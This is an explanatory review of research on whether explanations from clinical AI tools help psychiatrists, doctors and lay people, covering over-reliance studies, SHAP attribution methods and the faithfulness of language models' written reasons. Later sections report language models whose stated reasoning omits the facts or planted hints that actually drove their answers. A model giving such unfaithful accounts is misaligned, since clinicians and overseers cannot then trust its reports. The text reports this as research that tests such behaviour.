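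Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The most familiar group tended to rate the advice as more helpful and felt more confident, but scored lower.

The 5% figure is oddly low. Picking at random from the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and prescribers who ignored the tool should have matched it more often than that, since it usually recommended a drug that the experts thought best. The researchers recruited participants over two days, largely through social media, and gave each a $20 gift card. Some may simply have clicked through the scenarios, in which case the real effects of both advice and explanations would be larger than the measured ones.

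Reusing patients could also have masked effects on decisions. The 17 scenarios used only five patients, with the names and ages changed each time. A psychiatrist who recognised a patient may have repeated an earlier choice regardless of the new recommendation.

### Did the explanation do harm?

Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when they received wrong advice with a feature-based explanation. This was significantly lower than the 0.357 they scored without advice (p = 0.004), and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse.

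That comparison changes two things at once, because the clinicians who scored 0.357 saw neither an explanation nor any advice. Clinicians scored 0.262 when wrong advice came with an explanation and 0.298 when it came without one, so adding the explanation was associated with a fall of 0.036. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the published confidence intervals suggest that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.10 to a rise of about 0.03. The explanation may have done harm, but the evidence is inconclusive.

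Wrong advice was significantly worse than no advice when it came with a feature-based explanation, but not when it came without one. This doesn't establish that the explanation was to blame, because two results can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 line without being reliably different from each other. With five conditions there are ten possible pairs, and the researchers used a correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. For wrong advice without an explanation, the published figures imply a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction and about 0.3 after it.

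In a later set of slides, *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*, Jacobs puts the finding more strongly, saying that clinicians considered these explanations "more helpful" but that they "reduced accuracy". When the advice was wrong, clinicians rated it slightly more helpful with a feature-based explanation (3.48 out of 5) than in the other conditions (3.36 to 3.38). But the paper reports no significant effect of explanation type on these ratings, whether the advice was right or wrong.

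Clinicians rated correct advice about as helpful with the placebo (3.53) as with either of the real explanations (3.54), and slightly less helpful with no explanation (3.45). These differences could all be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that adding an empty sentence makes advice seem more helpful. They also give no sign that clinicians valued the content of the real explanations.

Clinicians' confidence didn't change either. It averaged 3.67 out of 5 both without advice and with wrong advice plus a feature-based explanation, although the average score for their decisions was about a quarter lower with the wrong advice. They seem to have noticed some difference in the advice, since they rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than right advice (3.40 compared with 3.52), but this didn't prevent worse decisions or lower their confidence.

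These results don't support the assumption behind the FDA's fourth condition, that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. When the advice was wrong, scores with the three kinds of explanation were both above and below the score with no explanation, and none of the differences was clear. The experiment isn't a full test of the assumption, though, because the FDA asks for much more than a list of four facts.

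The feature-based explanations also did not come from a model. The researchers had invented the advice, so the highlighted facts could not have produced it. The experiment shows how clinicians respond to something that looks like a reason, and a faithful explanation might have helped them more.

An experiment in general medicine had a similar result. Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of sudden breathing failure less accurately when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Image-based explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction, did not make up for the lost accuracy.

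### How a recommendation changes a doctor's mind

Primary care doctors prescribe many of the antidepressants that people take, and they often change their decision when software disagrees with them. The 420 American doctors in Kim and colleagues' survey about MedAssist, the invented tool, first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral. They then read either the short or the long description of the tool, saw what it recommended and made a final decision. Ryan, Yang and colleagues, in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, analysed how the decisions moved:

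| Doctor's first view of treatment | MedAssist's recommendation | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Treat | 67% | 27% |
| Against | Don't treat | 18% | 6% |
| In favour | Don't treat | 22% | 27% |
| In favour | Treat | 5% | 7% |

("Treat" here means to prescribe the antidepressant or make the referral.)

Two-thirds of the doctors who had been against treatment changed their minds when the tool recommended it. They were 3.7 times as likely to change as doctors whose view the tool supported. Ryan and colleagues describe them as nine times as likely, but nine is the ratio of the odds. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, only about 30 doctors who were against treatment saw a recommendation to treat, and about 20 of them changed their decision.

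Some doctors would have changed their decision anyway. Of those who were initially against treatment, 18% ended up in favour of it even though the tool had agreed with them. They may have been unsure, or may have reconsidered when asked again. If roughly 18% would have switched anyway, the tool's disagreement accounts for about 49 of the 67 percentage points. For doctors who were initially in favour of treatment, the same subtraction leaves 17 points.

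A recommendation to treat influenced doctors much more than a recommendation not to treat. Ryan and colleagues suggest that doctors worry about liability, because declining a treatment the software recommended may look worse afterwards than giving one it didn't recommend. This explanation is plausible for a patient who might be depressed.

Another possible explanation is the choice of patient. Most of the doctors initially thought she was a good candidate for treatment. The few who disagreed may have had weaker doubts, and a recommendation to treat would have pushed them towards the majority view. To separate the two explanations, the survey would have needed a second patient whom most doctors would leave untreated.

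The wording of the result may matter too. Ryan and colleagues describe this part of the experiment as a comparison of recommendations for and against treatment, but the study's protocol, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), describes it as a comparison of more certain and less certain AI output. If doctors read the recommendation not to treat as less certain, it was reasonable for them to give it less weight.

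The length of the description made no difference to doctors' decisions and no clear difference to their trust. The protocol presents the longer description as a possible alternative to explainable AI. Both versions described the system, and neither explained the result for the particular patient, so the study can't show what effect such an explanation would have had.

Doctors' accounts of the tool's influence didn't match their behaviour. Among those who had been against treatment and saw a recommendation to treat, 67% changed their decision, but only 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. Ryan and colleagues suggest that these doctors were unaware of its influence or unwilling to admit it. Among doctors who had favoured treatment and saw a recommendation against it, slightly more said the AI had made a difference (27%) than had changed their decision (22%), so the self-reports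 seem to be unreliable in both directions.

The study didn't define a right answer for the patient, so its results don't show whether the changed decisions were better. The 20 doctors may have improved their decisions by following MedAssist, or they may have given the woman a drug or a referral she didn't need.

### Written explanations for doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares how explanations affect people with and without medical training when they judge skin disease, where answers are clearer than in mental health. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

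In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They also rated their confidence. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some participants also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

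About half the participants decided first without the AI and then again with it. The others saw the AI's answer first and later reconsidered without it. The table shows how accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
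| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect. Wrong predictions reduced accuracy more when they came with a written explanation than with none, and this difference was statistically significant. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

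The written explanation still gave the best results overall because the AI was right five times in six. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula used to measure reliance, the explanation would help lay people on average if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A tool could easily exceed that threshold overall but fall below it for patients unlike those it was trained on, and lay people would have no way of knowing whether they were among those patients.

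The improvement was also mostly limited to harmless moles. AI assistance raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. Since half the images showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about 1 point. Reassurance about harmless moles is useful, but the assistance did little to reduce missed melanomas, which can be fatal.

The quality of the written explanations made surprisingly little difference to how far people followed them. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. Even when the dermatologists rated the explanations poor, lay people who read a written one did better on images the AI had got right than those who saw a heat map or similar images. The readers were presumably responding to the fluency of the text.

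When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V tended to describe ambiguous features as if they met the criteria for the wrong diagnosis. It seldom invented signs. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation correctly noted that the mole's two halves didn't match, but that alone didn't make it cancer. Wrong predictions with written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people who read these explanations were more confident in their wrong answers.

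A separate image model made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever that model predicted. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident, so another prompt or a newer model might have a different effect.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with AI. The gain was 25.8 points for doctors who saw only the prediction and 17.7 for those who also read a written explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", which is true of the averages but not firmly established.

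The AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist them. Part of this apparent resistance comes from the difficulty of the task. The doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy couldn't fall by 21 percentage points, as the lay people's did. A doctor who had no idea what a photograph showed and copied the AI's wrong answer would score the same as without the AI.

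The researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to check whether the harder task explained the contrast. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which supports the idea that training protects people. But one of the measures counts people as deferring to the AI if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Anyone who can't diagnose those photographs meets this definition, even if they ignored the AI completely, and students know less dermatology than doctors. A better test would record whether people gave the same wrong answer as the AI.

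Doctors also missed much of the AI's potential benefit. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the doctors' first choice was right only about a third of the time. Their list of three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have added the AI's answer without ranking it first. The psychiatrists in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment also underused the AI's advice. In both studies, people with clinical training who relied more on their own judgement missed a large improvement.

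The clearest benefit of written explanations for doctors was that their confidence better matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, the correlation was also stronger with written explanations than with the other kinds of AI support. Xu and colleagues think doctors were wary of the language model and so thought harder about its explanations. If so, a written explanation could help doctors know when to ask for a second opinion, even if it didn't improve their first diagnosis.

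This finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Judging from its p-value, the correlation of 0.49 comes from only about 26 data points, presumably one for each doctor. A correlation also doesn't show that confidence is at the right level. If every doctor were 30 percentage points too confident, confidence and accuracy could still be perfectly correlated.

Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, reports somewhat more cautiously that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

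Many people ask a chatbot whether they are depressed, and they belong to the lay group. Digital Health Insights cites a KFF poll in which a third of people said they used AI for advice on physical or mental health. People asking about depression know more about their own mood than a stranger knows about a photograph of a mole, which might help them reject a bad answer. But a written explanation that presents ordinary tiredness as a symptom would work much like one that presents an uneven mole as a cancer, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

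### Specialists who could use the reasons

Explanations have improved decisions in at least two recent experiments, both with doctors interpreting images. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI support alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. This measure of accuracy gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles. The average gain was modest, and accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, stayed the same for 22 and fell for 20.

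Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied whether the format of a language model's explanation affects how accurately physicians diagnose radiology cases. Physicians who saw the model's reasoning step by step were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw its answer without an explanation, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of alternative diagnoses. Physicians who saw the list were therefore slightly less accurate than those who saw no explanation.

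Spitzer and Hendriks conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. A rise in overall accuracy alone doesn't show this, because lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment were more accurate overall with written explanations but also accepted more of the AI's errors.

Still, the two results count against any general claim that explanations don't help clinicians. A likely reason for the difference is that a dermatologist can check an explanation's description of a mole's edge against the mole itself, then use her training to judge whether that description points to cancer. The psychiatrists in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment could confirm that the four highlighted facts were in the patient's history, but not that those facts made one antidepressant more likely to work than another. The explanation with prescribing rules came closer to giving them a usable argument.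 It had the highest average score when the advice was wrong, though its lead over the other explanations was too small to rule out chance.

If this account is right, explanations should help most in the parts of mental health care where clinicians can check a tool's reasons against evidence they can see. Diagnosing autism from written records is one such task. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds descriptions of behaviour in a child's records and labels each with the criterion it may meet in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. The tool then applies the manual's rules to suggest whether the child is autistic. A clinician can read each passage and decide whether the label fits.

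Leroy and colleagues compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians with and without a tool that suggests a diagnosis and labels passages. This comparison can show how the whole tool affects accuracy and confidence, but not how much of the effect comes from the labelled passages. Measuring that would require some clinicians to see only the suggested diagnosis.

Few experiments of this kind have involved psychiatrists or therapists. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a recent review, warns of two kinds of error. Psychologists may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. As evidence of this danger, the review cites a randomised study of physicians who used a language model.

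## Whether the stated reasons are the model's reasons

In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, the researchers made up both the advice and the reasons for it, so the reasons could not have produced the advice. The clinicians saw nothing on the screen that revealed this. A real tool's reasons can also make good clinical sense without being what led the model to its result.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the model's output, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. It can be one without being the other. *Building an early warning model for the risk of suicide attempt* describes a model for people with depression in which blood potassium is the second most influential input, behind age and ahead of sex and cognitive problems. Most psychiatrists would find potassium an odd reason to worry about someone, but the model may well have relied on it,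 perhaps because it happened to correlate with something else in that one hospital's patients. If so, an explanation that cites potassium is faithful even though it seems implausible.

It is easier to make the opposite mistake of accepting a model's stated reasons because they are plausible. *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media* reports that the word "die" and measures of sadness ranked highest among its model's stated reasons, and concludes that the model's decision-making "aligns with psychologically relevant indicators". Those inputs are sensible, but that isn't evidence that the model relied on them.

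A clinician can't tell from reading an explanation whether the model used the stated reason, because she compares that reason with what she knows about patients, not with the model's calculation. To check the calculation, she would have to change the inputs or look inside the model, and she can't do either with a finished report.

Researchers also sometimes confuse plausibility with faithfulness. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) scores explanations partly by whether they pick out the same passages as expert annotators. It calls this faithfulness, but such agreement measures plausibility. A model that judged depression by the length of a post would get full marks on this measure if it then quoted the passages the experts chose.

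### How feature attributions can mislead

Suppose a model adds 10 points to a patient's risk score for insomnia and ignores fatigue. Half the people in the population have both symptoms and the rest have neither. The average person therefore gets 5 points and a patient with both symptoms gets 10. SHAP, which averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could go in, has to divide the 5-point difference between insomnia and fatigue. Two versions of SHAP divide it differently:

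| Order | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia goes in first | Insomnia 5, fatigue 0 | Insomnia 5, fatigue 0 |
| Fatigue goes in first | Insomnia 5, fatigue 0 | Insomnia 0, fatigue 5 |
| Average | Insomnia 5, fatigue 0 | Insomnia 2.5, fatigue 2.5 |

The versions make different assumptions about the inputs that haven't been added yet. Interventional SHAP ignores the link between symptoms, so when fatigue is added first, the calculation still gives the patient a 50% chance of insomnia. The expected score stays at 5, and fatigue gets no credit. Observational SHAP takes into account that everyone in this population who is tired also has insomnia, so adding fatigue first raises the expected score from 5 to 10.

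A clinician who sees 2.5 points for each symptom would naturally conclude that the model used both. If she knows the patient is tired because of anaemia, she might subtract 2.5 points from the score, or expect it to fall once the anaemia is treated. Either would be a mistake, because the model never used fatigue. She might also count the two symptoms as separate pieces of evidence.

She would also underestimate how much insomnia adds to the score. If the patient is awake at night because of a new baby, all 10 points insomnia adds are in doubt, but even interventional SHAP shows only 5, because it compares the patient with the average person rather than with someone who sleeps well.

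Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version of SHAP is useful. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Observational SHAP still credited BMI with part of the prediction, because BMI is correlated with the inputs the model used. That would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model worked, but the same method could reveal that a model was using a stand-in for ethnicity after its developers had deliberately left ethnicity out.

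Chen and colleagues prefer interventional SHAP for most explanations, since the aim is usually to explain the model. They tested this on loan applications by setting each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the inputs were ranked using interventional SHAP. Observational SHAP was better for learning about the world. In simulated data on how cancer patients respond to a drug, it identified more of the genes that affected the response.

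Interventional SHAP also has a drawback. To separate insomnia from fatigue, it has to run the model on imaginary patients who have one without the other, and this population contains no such patients. This is harmless if the model simply adds 10 points, but a more complicated model could produce almost any output for combinations absent from its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this problem with correlated inputs.

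Specialists still disagree about which version of SHAP to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group that recommends interventional SHAP for almost everything and another that prefers observational SHAP for managing risk. It also cites a catalogue of four different quantities that are all called Shapley values. Their charts look the same, so a clinician can't tell which quantity a chart shows unless the developer tells her.

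### When attribution methods disagree

Researchers who build depression models rarely compare explanation methods. Of the studies covered by *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, 70% used SHAP and 15% used LIME, which fits a simple model to the main model's predictions for slightly altered versions of a patient's data. Only 5% used both. The review also gives an example of a patient whose high risk "stems from" insomnia and other factors. This wording is mistaken because SHAP shows how much each factor contributed to the model's prediction, not what caused the patient's risk.

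The few comparisons on mental health data have had mixed results. *Explainable artificial intelligence models for predicting risk of suicide* used health records from Quebec and ranked inputs both by the size of their regression weights and by SHAP. The top five by weight were psychotherapy visits with a psychiatrist, mood and anxiety disorders, substance use disorders, age and accidental injury. The top five by SHAP also included age and psychotherapy visits, but the other three were specialist visits for physical illness and two regional health budgets. Some difference is expected, because the two lists may describe different models and a weight depends on the units of its input. Still, a psychiatrist would draw very different conclusions from a list that includes substance use than from one that includes regional budgets.

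*Development and External Validation of a Prediction Model to Identify Suicide Attempters*, a study of adolescents with depression, used SHAP and permutation importance to find which inputs mattered most to its model. Permutation importance shuffles one input at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. The two methods largely agreed, with past self-harm, disclosure of suicidal thoughts, poor sleep and anxiety important in both.

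Agreement between models' explanations can also be weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* found similar SHAP patterns in two models and took this to validate the rankings. But both models were built from decision trees by closely related methods, so if SHAP misrepresented one, it would probably misrepresent the other in the same way. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* is more careful because it checks how stable the rankings are when the data are resampled.

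Sometimes the explanation describes a different model from the one that gave the result. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* applies SHAP and LIME to simpler models than the combination that makes its final predictions. The paper acknowledges this and limits its conclusions accordingly, but a clinician who saw only the charts couldn't tell.

The clearest figures on disagreement between explanation methods come from other areas of medicine. *Explainability in action* compared how SHAP and LIME ranked the most important inputs to the same model, on four healthcare datasets. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08, for diabetic eye disease, to 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Agreement also varied widely between patients, and a tiny amount of random noise could change a LIME explanation without changing the prediction. *Quantifying the imputation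 paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and found no correlation above 0.11 between any two of them.

The methods measure different things, so low agreement doesn't show that any of them is broken. But the top reason on a clinician's screen may depend on which method the developer installed. These comparisons are worth repeating on depression and suicide models, where the methods have plenty of room to differ because symptoms tend to occur together.

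### Testing the reasons language models give

Researchers can test a language model's written reasons without looking inside it. They ask for a result with reasons, change one fact in the input and ask again. If the model rated a patient at high risk of suicide and gave hopelessness as the reason, removing every mention of hopelessness should lower the rating. If the rating stays the same, the model may not have based it on hopelessness. The test can also reveal omissions, such as when swapping the patient's sex changes the rating but the rationale never mentioned sex.

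Most studies of depression and suicide risk seem not to have included this test. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, had five language models screen 555 interviews about stressful experiences for depression, anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They compared the results with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. When GPT-4.1 Mini missed an anxiety disorder or PTSD, its rationale often mentioned the symptoms but also good coping, support from others or normal functioning.

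Zhu and colleagues analysed only the text of the rationales, so they warn against concluding that the model detected the symptoms but gave more weight to signs of coping and support. To test this, they would have had to delete the passages about coping and support from the interviews and run the model again.

The same model was 86% accurate on depression, but only 81 of the 555 people had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time. A tool can evidently produce a clinical-sounding rationale for every patient while being barely more accurate than such a program.

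Written reasoning can still reveal problems with a model, whether or not it influenced the model's answers. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) gave language models descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or ordinary troubles, followed by survey questions designed to detect stigma. The reasoning contained substantially more stigma than the multiple-choice answers revealed, so a hospital that checked only the answers would have missed some of it.

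The most informative psychiatric example is a single exam question about an eating disorder, from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025). Matton, Ness and colleagues tested three language models on 30 questions from American medical licensing exams. They removed one fact at a time, collected 50 answers to each version and measured how much the answers changed. They then compared these changes with how often the models' explanations implied that each fact had mattered.

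In the eating disorder question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is overweight and refuses hospital meals. The model has to choose her long-term treatment. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the facts compared as follows:

| Fact | Effect of removing it (0 = none) | How often explanations cited it |
|---|---|---|
| She was alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
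| Her vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The fact with the largest effect on the model's output never appeared in its explanations. A psychiatrist would find the reasons that did appear, such as low blood pressure and refusal of treatment, reasonable to mention and would have no cause to suspect that anything was missing.

Across all 30 questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often the explanations cited it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three estimates are very uncertain, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

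Larger tests on the same exam questions give lower figures but are harder to interpret. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models for the clinical concepts behind each of 150 answers, then removed those concepts from the question one by one. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Removing a symptom, the type of concept that matters most in psychiatry, changed it 19.2% of the time.

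This test counts a reason as unused whenever the other reasons are enough without it. The DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, including low mood or loss of interest. If a patient has seven symptoms, including both of those, removing any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged. A program that followed the manual exactly would therefore score zero for faithfulness on this patient, even though it had counted every symptom.

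Redundant clues may also explain the paper's finding that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). Easy questions probably contain several clues that point to the same answer, so models get them right and no single clue is decisive. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Chance could also make cited concepts seem more important than they were. The models sometimes changed their answers when asked exactly the same question again, so some of the changes after a concept was removed may have been random.

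The reasons were also unstable. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of key factors overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average, although the answer usually stayed the same. Some of this variation may be different wording for the same idea. Even so, a clinician who ran the tool twice might well get the same diagnosis with different reasons.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 exam questions. Only about 10% of the stated reasoning steps changed the answer when the researchers blanked out the matching part of the question. Removing steps slightly lowered average accuracy for all three models. The researchers also report that it improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares two rates, and ChatGPT-5's rate of improvement rests on the only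 eight questions it had got wrong.

In their other main test, which doesn't depend on redundant clues, they added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of cases. Something similar could happen in a clinic if a referral letter says "probably bipolar" and the tool gives the same diagnosis, then lists symptoms as its reasons. The psychiatrist would mistake a repeat of the referrer's opinion for an independent one.

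Tests that give models hints can make them look less faithful than they are, according to work cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Some faults have also lessened. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that the position of the right answer among the options strongly influenced older models, which never mentioned it. Position made little difference in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment.

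The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

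gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they reached their answers. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. That counts against tools in which a separate language model writes the rationale, as in CHiRPE.

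However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. The datasets included diabetes and breast cancer but no psychiatric conditions, and each case was a short list of facts. A psychiatric history is much longer and vaguer, so there is more that a model could leave out of its explanation.

It isn't clear that better models will explain themselves more faithfully. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) tested 75 models and found that faithfulness improved with model size within each family. Mayne and colleagues saw the same trend in two families of open models but not in commercial ones.

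Looking inside a model can settle cases that these tests can't. In one example described by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had partly relied on a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and found no clinical study that compared a model's internal processing with its written reasons.

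Some developers already treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of how it works, without such studies. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the written steps as an account of how the model worked.

### Reasons a clinician can check

The surest way to get faithful reasons is to use a model whose calculation can itself serve as the explanation. If the insomnia model displayed its weights, the clinician would see 10 for insomnia and 0 for fatigue without anyone having to choose a version of SHAP.

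Cynthia Rudin holds that interpretable models need not be less accurate. In support of this view, a paper quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argues that many powerful models do well on benchmarks by fitting quirks of the benchmark data. A model with a simpler structure, or with medical knowledge built in, should then hold up better on other data. The VHA's suicide model is a possible counterexample, because the new ensemble identifies cases better than the regression it replaced. But the ensemble also uses about ten times as many predictors, so the improvement may not come from its more complex structure.

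The weights accurately describe how the model makes predictions, but they may not reflect how each symptom affects the illness. In the example, insomnia and fatigue always occur together, so a model that gave fatigue all 10 points, or each symptom 5, would predict exactly as well. Fatigue could therefore be harmful even though this model gives it a weight of 0 and ignores it.

Readable rules let experts find mistakes. In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (2025), language models turned written diagnostic criteria into programs that apply them step by step. Three models that diagnosed ten test patients directly got seven, eight and nine right. The programs they wrote got at most seven right. Gemini's program checked only current symptoms, so it missed a patient whose history pointed to bipolar II disorder. After experts corrected a program, it got all ten right.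 Ten patients are far too few to establish its accuracy, but nobody could have corrected a language model's direct diagnosis in this way. The program still depends on someone deciding correctly whether each symptom is present.

Other tools leave that decision to a language model, which rates one symptom at a time. *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* (2025) describes a system that uses a person's social media posts to fill in a standard depression questionnaire. With the PHQ-9, 69% of the people it flagged had depression. With the BDI-II, it flagged 76% of the people who had depression. The paper concludes that using questionnaires can work better than asking the language model directly whether someone is depressed. A clinician can see which symptoms pushed the total over the threshold and correct any ratings she knows to be wrong. She can rely on the addition, but she still can't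 see why the model gave each symptom its rating.

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Keller (2026) looks for specific symptoms in the model's internal activity rather than relying on what the model writes about itself. Patterns in the activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, ranked texts by mood, physical symptoms and suicidality in the same order as clinicians did. A single pattern for depression scored a depressive text higher than a non-depressive one about 79% of the time. These results show that the model represents these symptoms, but not that it uses those representations when it rates a patient.

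Quoted evidence is the kind of explanation that depends least on whether the model reports its real reasons. The system in *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (2025) cites the client's words for or against each DSM-5 criterion. If the tool quotes a patient as saying "I can't see the point of next year", a clinician can confirm that the patient said it and decide for herself whether it suggests hopelessness. Her judgement then rests on the patient's words, so it matters little whether those words also led to the model's assessment.

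Checking is harder when the tool makes a claim about the patient's words instead of quoting them. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students checked 359 claims from a language model's rationales against interview transcripts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with one another was 0.42 on whether the transcript supported a claim and 0.58 on whether the model's inference was correct. It was only 0.04 on whether the model had judged severity correctly, and the researchers dropped that question. Two clinicians who check the same claim may therefore disagree, especially about how ill the patient is.

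Quotations also can't show what the tool left out. A patient may say early in an interview that she can't see the point of next year and later describe the holiday she has booked. If the tool quotes only the first remark, the quotation is accurate but misleading. Requiring quotations for and against the tool's assessment would help, but only reading the transcript would reveal a remark that the tool had missed.

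## Feedback to users about their mood and to therapists about their sessions

The person a tool assesses should find it easiest to check the result. Patients know how they feel, while a clinician can compare a reading of a patient's mood only with what the patient says and does. Therapists can likewise compare a score for their session with their memory of it. In experiments, though, some people made excuses for readings that didn't match their mood, and others changed their view of their own feelings to fit the reading.

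### A meter that moved at random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) tested the first version of the E-meter, which displayed a gauge but could not detect emotion. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. According to the caption, the gauge showed the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was. As they typed, each word of more than four letters moved the gauge slightly up or down at random, and over time it drifted towards one end. Short words such as "the" did not move it, so it appeared to pick out the words that mattered.

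Participants rated the meter's accuracy from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). The median rating was 5, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate. Springer and colleagues take this as a sign that people too readily trust software presented as intelligent.

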